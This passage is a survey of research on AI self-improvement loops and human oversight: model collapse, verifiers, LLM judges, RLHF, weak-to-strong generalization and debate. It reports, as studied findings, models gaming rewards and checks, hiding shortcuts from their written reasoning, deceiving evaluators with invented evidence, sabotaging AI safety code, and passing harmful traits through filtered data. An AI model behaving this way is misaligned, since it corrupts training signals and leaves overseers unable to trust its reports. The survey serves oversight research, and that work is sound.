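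Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the previous model's continuations of that text. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that the original model would never produce. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text by searching for high-probability continuations, which may explain some of the shift towards predictable text.

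### Keeping the original data

Many early experiments discarded all the old data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data normally accumulates, and show that keeping the old data changes the result. They analysed linear regression, where each model's predictions, plus random noise, become the next model's training labels. The table compares three ways of using the data, with the first model's error set to 1.

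| Models trained | New data replaces old | Synthetic data only, but more each round | New data joins all the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the last column, the error after n rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645). The data added in round i makes up 1/i of the total at that point, so its noise shifts the model by an amount proportional to 1/i. The error is squared, so each round adds a term proportional to 1/i².

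Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models. They pretrained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then trained new models on stories generated by earlier ones. Test loss rose when the generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Models trained on equally large but purely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered as well as the amount of data. Accumulation helped image models less. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces.

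Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a bleaker conclusion. They mix real and synthetic data in fixed proportions and let the total grow. In their simplest case, the error is about

σ²d/n + p₂²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, d the number of input dimensions, n the number of examples, p₂ the synthetic share and c² the mismatch between the synthetic data and reality. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, extra data eventually stops helping.

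Dohmatob and colleagues say that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) attributes a figure of 0.1% to the same work. But if σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share adds only 0.0001 to the error, which exceeds the first term only when there are more than 10,000 examples per input dimension. A 50% share adds 0.25, which exceeds the first term once there are more than four. In tests with small GPT-2 models, synthetic stories slowed improvement, but the researchers inferred the eventual plateau from their theory.

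These results are compatible because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The two papers also assume different faults in the synthetic data. In the regression with accumulating data, the faults come from random noise, and larger samples reduce them. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data follows a wrong rule, and collecting more of it does not correct the rule. A loop whose judge always accepts the same bad argument is closer to the second case.

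Inconsistent definitions add to the disagreement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare data seriously but consider the most catastrophic forecasts unrealistic, because those forecasts assume that developers delete all earlier data.

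That loss can be hard to see in an overall score. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated which maths skills Llama 3 8B had before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. The results suggest that training strengthened the model's strong skills and weakened its weak ones, much like the Matthew effect in filtered training sets.

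### Why a filter helps, and where it leads

None of these results involves checking the synthetic data, which most self-improvement loops do. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, added an imperfect verifier to a classification problem with two possible labels. Suppose that a share p of the generated labels is wrong, and that the verifier accepts a share φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the trained classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

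p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and perfectly wrong if p is above that threshold. The condition simply means that most of the accepted labels are right. A verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones could therefore cope with an error rate just under 90%. Real tasks have limited data and more than two possible answers, so the change is less abrupt.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix. They then trained new models on its answers. Training on ten million unverified answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had learned from, produced a worse model. Keeping only answers within 1% of the correct value nearly doubled accuracy.

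A model that writes better output is not always better at selecting training data. In a news summarisation test, Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting Llama 2's summaries by how well Llama 3 could predict them worked about as well as random selection. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy for Llama 2 to learn.

A verifier's biases matter more over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, repeated filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's own estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is centred on 1, and each round halves the model's distance from that estimate. A model that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.25, then 0.63, then 0.81. Its error halves in the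 first round and then grows towards 1, so an early gain is weak evidence that a loop will keep improving the model.

Yi and colleagues saw a milder version in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell quickly and levelled off at 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. The filter had passed on information from images that the generator had not been trained on. With weaker filters, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

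### Recursive pretraining of OLMo-2

Most of these experiments used small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens of text and was then pretrained further on them. The table shows average scores on six tests when the model generated its training text from an empty prompt.

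| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Own text, round 1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Own text, round 2 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| Own text, round 3 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| A billion tokens of curated real text | 60.6 | 65.3 |

The results were similar when the model continued short extracts of real text. The drops are small, but the comparison with curated text suggests that the synthetic data, not the training settings, caused them. Selecting text that was more predictable to the model did not produce a gain either, nor did selecting less predictable text.

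Loss of variety may not be the main cause. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the diversity of the generated text and test scores, although their diversity measure, the average similarity between texts, could miss the loss of rare facts. When GPT-4o compared samples from the smaller model's data, it preferred real text to generated text 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third, which points to falling quality.

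Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on outside knowledge that people build into the process. Their experiments support the claim that unguided self-training fails, but they did not test a loop that included such knowledge, for example through an answer key or a carefully designed prompt. They also ran only three rounds, so it is unclear whether the decline would continue.

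### Rewards for agreement

A loop can also fail because it selects for the wrong thing. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for matching its own majority vote on maths problems, as TTRL does. At first, accuracy rose about as much as it did with true labels. When training continued, the model learned to give much the same final answer to every question, which earned high rewards but made accuracy collapse.

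The formula for the reward shows why this can happen. If π(a | x) is the share of the model's attempts at question x that end in answer a, the expected reward is roughly

max_a π(a | x).

The reward for agreement reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every attempt ends in the same answer, right or wrong. Early in training, the most common answer is often right, so more agreement means more accuracy. Later, the model can increase agreement more easily by ignoring the question and repeating one answer. On 100 problems with 100 different answers, a model that always gives one of those answers gets full reward on every problem but solves only one.

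Training cannot easily undo this loss of diversity, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all agree. Like the Gaussian with no variance, the model no longer produces the alternatives it would need to recover.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to stop training early, using a small set of labelled problems to detect the decline. Another is to take the votes from a frozen earlier model, so that training cannot make the labels easier to match, but these votes never improve. Starting with easier problems also helps because the votes on them are more reliable. An answer key prevents this failure, since giving the same answer to every problem would receive almost no reward.

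### Judges that prefer familiar text

Using a language model as the judge avoids the vote but introduces other biases. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above those of other writers even when human raters saw no difference in quality. Fine-tuning models to recognise their own text strengthened this preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offers a simpler explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

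The two explanations have different consequences for a loop. In Self-Rewarding training, the model compares only its own answers, so a fixed bonus for its own writing would apply to all of them and cancel out. A bonus for predictable text would instead lead the model to favour the most predictable answer in each group. Training on those choices would reduce variety and reward style over substance.

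The bias also distorts evaluation. If the same model judges both the training data and the final result, scores may rise because the new model writes more in the style the judge rates highly. Using judges from other model families helps, but they can have the same biases, such as rating longer answers higher. Human ratings or tasks with checkable answers provide stronger evidence.

The more answers a judge has to choose from, the more likely it is to pick one it overrates. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are bad ones that the judge wrongly ranks above every good answer. Training that keeps one answer at random will keep a bad one 1% of the time, but training that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers will keep a bad one 63% of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It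 can arise without any intention to deceive, because selection favours any answer the judge overrates.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Penalising bad behaviour can also go wrong if the penalty depends on the model's account of what it did. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

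The penalty could apply only to shortcuts that appeared in the reasoning, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning them. Google cites this case to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This lets developers keep using the reasoning to spot problems, although it may be incomplete even without a penalty.

A data filter could have the same effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers take a shortcut and 11 of those do not mention it. A filter that discards every answer that mentions a shortcut removes 89 and keeps the 11. A model trained on the remaining data sees far fewer shortcuts, but all of them are hidden. Checking what the model did, for instance by inspecting the files it changed, avoids relying on the model's own account.

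### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unwanted behaviour can spread through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it write number sequences. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

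Harmful traits also spread from teacher to student. A teacher model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on its filtered number sequences also began to give some harmful answers. So did students trained on its correct solutions to maths problems, which would have passed a check against an answer key.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The mathematics of a single small training step helps explain this. Let the student start at weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about

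ηJᵀJδ.

The dot product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, moves the student toward the teacher or, to first order, leaves it no further away. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer holds.

Self-improvement loops usually meet the condition that the teacher and student share a starting model. ReST-EM, for example, fine-tunes the original pretrained model on answers from a model derived from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues do not show that every trait spreads this way, and mixing data sources may weaken the effect. But the student may still acquire a trait after its visible signs are removed from the data. Developers can test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using its output, and the student after training.

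### Unsafe changes during self-improvement

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, without an attacker or deliberately harmful data. The paper examines changes that agents make to their own weights, memory, tools and workflow. Models trained on data they had generated themselves, including some trained with Absolute Zero, tended to behave less safely afterwards.

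An agent's memory can make it behave worse even when its weights stay fixed. In one example, a customer service agent whose memory showed that past refunds had led to good ratings began offering refunds that customers had not requested. In another test, a coding agent's accumulated experience nearly halved the share of harmful requests it refused. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped, but did not fully restore safe behaviour.

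Learning to hack rewards on one task can also change how a model behaves on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it became more likely to misbehave in other ways that earned no reward. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made its chat responses look safe, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

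One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It still cheated, but the spread to other behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model a general disregard for what people want only when it goes against instructions. Fixing the tasks so that cheating earns no reward is more direct, but it requires finding the flaws first.

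### What an external check can catch

Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's self-assessment, and argue that stronger checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Even a check that never misjudges an answer can't prevent every failure, because it evaluates one answer at a time and covers only the properties it was built to measure.

| Failure | Does an accurate check on each answer prevent it? | What else helps |
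|---|---|---|
| The model trains on its own wrong answers | Yes, where the check applies | Human review where it does not |
| The model learns to agree with itself | Yes, if the check replaces the vote | Stopping early, if no check is available |
| Right answers become less varied | No | Keeping original data and rare solutions |
| Cheating on a task with a flawed test | No, because the test itself is wrong | Better tests and inspection of the work |
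| The model hides its shortcuts | Not if the check sees only the final answer | Monitoring actions, without penalising written reasoning |
| Unwanted traits pass through correct data | No | Testing the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks |

Developers can also run these tests on each model before it generates new data, so that if they find an unwanted trait they can go back one round instead of starting again. If they test only the final model, a trait from an early round may already have shaped the data for every later one.

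## When human feedback stops telling the model much

Human raters can notice problems that an answer key misses, but only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. Yang and colleagues expect raters' feedback to become less informative as models approach human ability. How quickly that happens depends on how often raters are right and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### What one label is worth

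Much human feedback consists of comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and that the rater picks correctly with probability q. In information theory, the rater is then a noisy channel, and each label carries

1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H(q) is the uncertainty that remains after we see the label.

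| Rater is right | Information per label | Labels that carry as much as one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1 bit | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 34 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 138 |

If raters' accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, developers need about 18 times as many labels to get the same amount of information. When accuracy q is close to 50%, each label provides roughly 2.9(q − ½)² bits, so halving a rater's advantage over chance cuts the information per label to a quarter.

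The factor of 18 is a best case, because it assumes that training combines labels from many different pairs efficiently. Voting on each pair separately takes more labels. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, about 40 raters have to vote on a pair for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

Developers rarely know q, the probability that a rater's label is correct, but they can measure how often raters agree. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. They agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time, while the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. Two equally accurate raters with independent errors agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 63% agreement would mean each is right about 75% of the time, and 56% would mean about 67%, or 0.09 bits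 of information per label. If raters make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and these estimates of their accuracy are too high. Some disagreements are also matters of taste, with no correct label.

### Why shared mistakes are worse than noise

By the formula, a label that is wrong 90% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 90% of the time, because developers could reverse it. But they can do this only if they know the labels are usually wrong. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training on their labels teaches the model to give confident wrong answers.

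Adding raters does not help when they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater judges 60% of pairs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. If they all misjudge the same 40% of pairs, a vote of any size is right only 60% of the time.

Wu tested how much it matters which labels are wrong by reversing 30% of the labels used to train a small reward model. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the clearest winners changed 23% of the model's preferences. Reversing them on the closest pairs changed 40%, almost as many as reversing a random half of the labels (44%). Human raters are probably most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so tests that use random errors may understate the effect of real ones.

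Standard measurements can fail to show the damage from wrong labels. Reversing a random 10% of labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. With half of the labels reversed, the reward model was no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 answers. Yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the errors either. In some of Wu's trials, the next page presented the answer the participant had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. The 91% figure is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because participants had already recorded their real choice, but the result suggests that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a careful judgement.

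### Training on approval

So far q has been fixed, but training on human feedback can lower it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains a reward model on human judgements, then trains the language model to score well on that reward model. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. People judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

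| | Reading, reward from judgements of similar answers | Reading, reward from general chat preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On programming, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. For balanced pairs, that would reduce the information in each label from 0.10 bits to 0.005, about a twentieth as much. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

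After training, the reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness does not explain the result. When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, the models did get better at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less.

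The models were small and are now several years old, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. The programming experiment also replaced human approval with an automatic reward of 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The result therefore also shows the risk of relying on incomplete tests.

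*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that human feedback becomes less informative because optimising for approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that half of a model's flawed answers contain obvious errors, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Out of 100 flawed answers, reviewers accept 10 with obvious errors and 45 with subtle ones. If the next model's flawed answers have the same mix as the accepted ones, equally skilled reviewers will catch only 23% of them, down from 45%, because more of the errors are subtle.

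### Weak supervisors and strong students

A strong model might still learn what its raters were trying to reward and ignore their mistakes. To test this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of human raters. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

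PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

In one experiment, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled pictures to train a stronger student model. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the old classifier's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

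The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of simple changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to over 40% when the models were close in size | Training through a series of intermediate models helped, especially for large students |
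| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Intermediate models did not help |

The last row is the most relevant to RLHF, and it has the weakest results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends heavily on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In a simplified test, Burns and colleagues gave students labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. Students did much better than their labels when the mistakes were random, but barely improved on them when the mistakes followed a pattern they could reproduce exactly. Students also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes if training went on too long. This may be a bigger problem with human raters, because a model trained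 on vast amounts of human writing is probably good at predicting human mistakes.

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that the effect is fragile, but also that researchers can extend it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on data that differed from the supervisor's training data. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its weak supervisor.

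Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel. A student with 4 billion parameters had to learn from a supervisor with half a billion to predict preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

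That method also worked on maths and code. Another of the agents' methods improved results by only 0.5 points, within the noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data. The agents could also submit any number of solutions for scoring against correct labels, which nobody would have for a task that people cannot judge.

### Running the code or checking the proof

The most direct replacement for a rater is a program that checks the answer. This works only for tasks with a precise definition of success, which Bowkis and colleagues call "crisp". In a "fuzzy" task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, experts may disagree even about what a good answer looks like.

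Test suites are often less complete than they seem. In one case from Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a program the model wrote after RLHF passed every test the evaluator had thought of, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A program it wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

A proof checker such as Lean has no such gaps, because it verifies every step. However, it confirms only the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. For example, if someone accidentally states a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd, any conclusion about them can be proved, because no such numbers exist. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

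### Written principles and rubrics

When no program can check an answer, a language model can judge it against written instructions. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles and is then fine-tuned on the revised answers. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices become the preference data for reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues note that the method still begins with a phase of RLHF.

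A rubric awards points for specific things, such as giving the right dose or mentioning a dangerous interaction when answering a medical question. Narrow questions are easier to judge than overall quality, but the rubric's author has to anticipate what matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that such remedies often bring human experts back in to design the rubrics and curate the data.

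Clear instructions do not stop a model from exploiting its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model judging only whether the final answer was correct. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Having the judge compare two solutions led to reward hacking even sooner.

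Model judges can also be easy to sway. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always corrected the false claim. But when Wu explicitly pressured models to change their choice, they gave in a median of 91% of the time across 13 models. A judge in a training loop doesn't normally face this kind of conversation, but the answers it judges can contain similar pressure.

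### Critics that help people

Another option is to keep the human rater and add a model that points out possible flaws. This works only if the model finds real problems and the rater can check each one. Checking whether line 40 of a program divides by zero is much easier than deciding whether the whole program works.

In the earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues summarise, critiques from models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critics will keep up with the models they assess.

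The problems a critic invents matter more as answers improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If 20 out of 100 answers are flawed, it flags 16 flawed answers and 8 sound ones. If only two are flawed, it flags on average 1.6 flawed answers and 9.8 sound ones. A rater who trusts the critic without checking would then reject more sound answers than flawed ones.

### Debate

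In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that each side will expose the other's false claims in a way the judge can follow. This works only if honest arguments are more persuasive than dishonest ones, at least when both sides argue equally well.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

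The gain is real, but the signal is still weak. On balanced pairs, a judge who is right 57.6% of the time supplies less than 0.02 bits per label. Groups using a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, which gives about 0.07 bits per group verdict. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports higher accuracy after debate, at 70.1% for people and 78.5% for language models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

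Debate has had mixed results with model judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on code and logic puzzles, and compared debate with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This hypothesis is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

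Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. RLHF had made this error more common in the experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

These experiments used debate only to judge answers. Kenton and colleagues used it in training, with one model learning both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. If the judge scored a solution r, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

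| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment is much safer.

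Debate gives a model another way to exploit the judge, though. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. They consider this kind of exploitation the default outcome unless developers restrict the players. The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it was rewarded for attacks. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then recovered much of the lost accuracy. These experiments used maths problems, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to separate persuasion from sound reasoning where there is no objective answer.

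### A proof and a research project

Two results from late 2026 show how much depends on the task. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (New York Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) adds that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

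People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim, but they don't have to trust the model or a human referee to confirm the proof. Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not it is elegant, persuasive or something a person could have written. When judging whether the proof establishes the formal statement, q is effectively 1, even if the model is far better at mathematics than the people using it. The proof doesn't show how the model was trained, since a model could produce it after learning from proof checkers, human ratings or its own judgements.

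For the second result, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

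If one of these models judged research in a training loop, that preference would make it mislabel exactly the pairs it could learn most from. Because judges generally favour their own writing, the mistake would probably recur in later rounds. The human graders could still see the difference, and they also found a 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Expert feedback is therefore still very informative for this kind of work, but it is expensive because it comes from people who know the job rather than from someone with three minutes to read each answer.

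Mistakes in open-ended research can also take a long time to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that scientists usually correct errors when later work fails to confirm the original findings. They argue that in AI safety research this correction may come too late, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

### Who chooses the checks

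All of these replacements for raters still depend on human decisions. In the experiments above, people posed the maths problems, wrote the judge's instructions and limited the length of critiques after seeing what went wrong without a limit. By this argument, human supervision has moved from individual answers to the choice of tasks, rubrics and checks.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues similarly expect the main bottleneck in automated research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. Their own agents found several shortcuts. On the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so the agents could predict the labels without learning anything from the weak supervisor. The human researchers had to recognise this as cheating, because the shortcut produced a good score.

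But models are taking over this work too. Chu and colleagues retrain their judge in every round without new human labels, and Lee and colleagues have a model evaluate its own research and redesign its workflow. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents propose both the training methods and the data for reducing ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviours while largely preserving general ability.

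In these examples people still set the final standard, although the reply is convincing about how much of the work models can do. In the first, the judge began as a reward model trained on curated preferences. In the second, researchers chose the outside models that did the scoring, and in the third, public benchmarks defined success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that such benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that people have to keep adapting them as models improve. It tested general ability only in maths, college-level knowledge and instruction following, so any damage to other skills could have gone undetected.

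As people make fewer decisions, each one affects more of the training. A rater who mislabels one pair adds one bad example, but a loophole in a test can reward every answer that exploits it. Extra labels cannot average away this kind of shared error. Models could help find such loopholes, or choose the standard themselves. People would then have to judge whether the model had chosen well, a fuzzy task of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to supervise.
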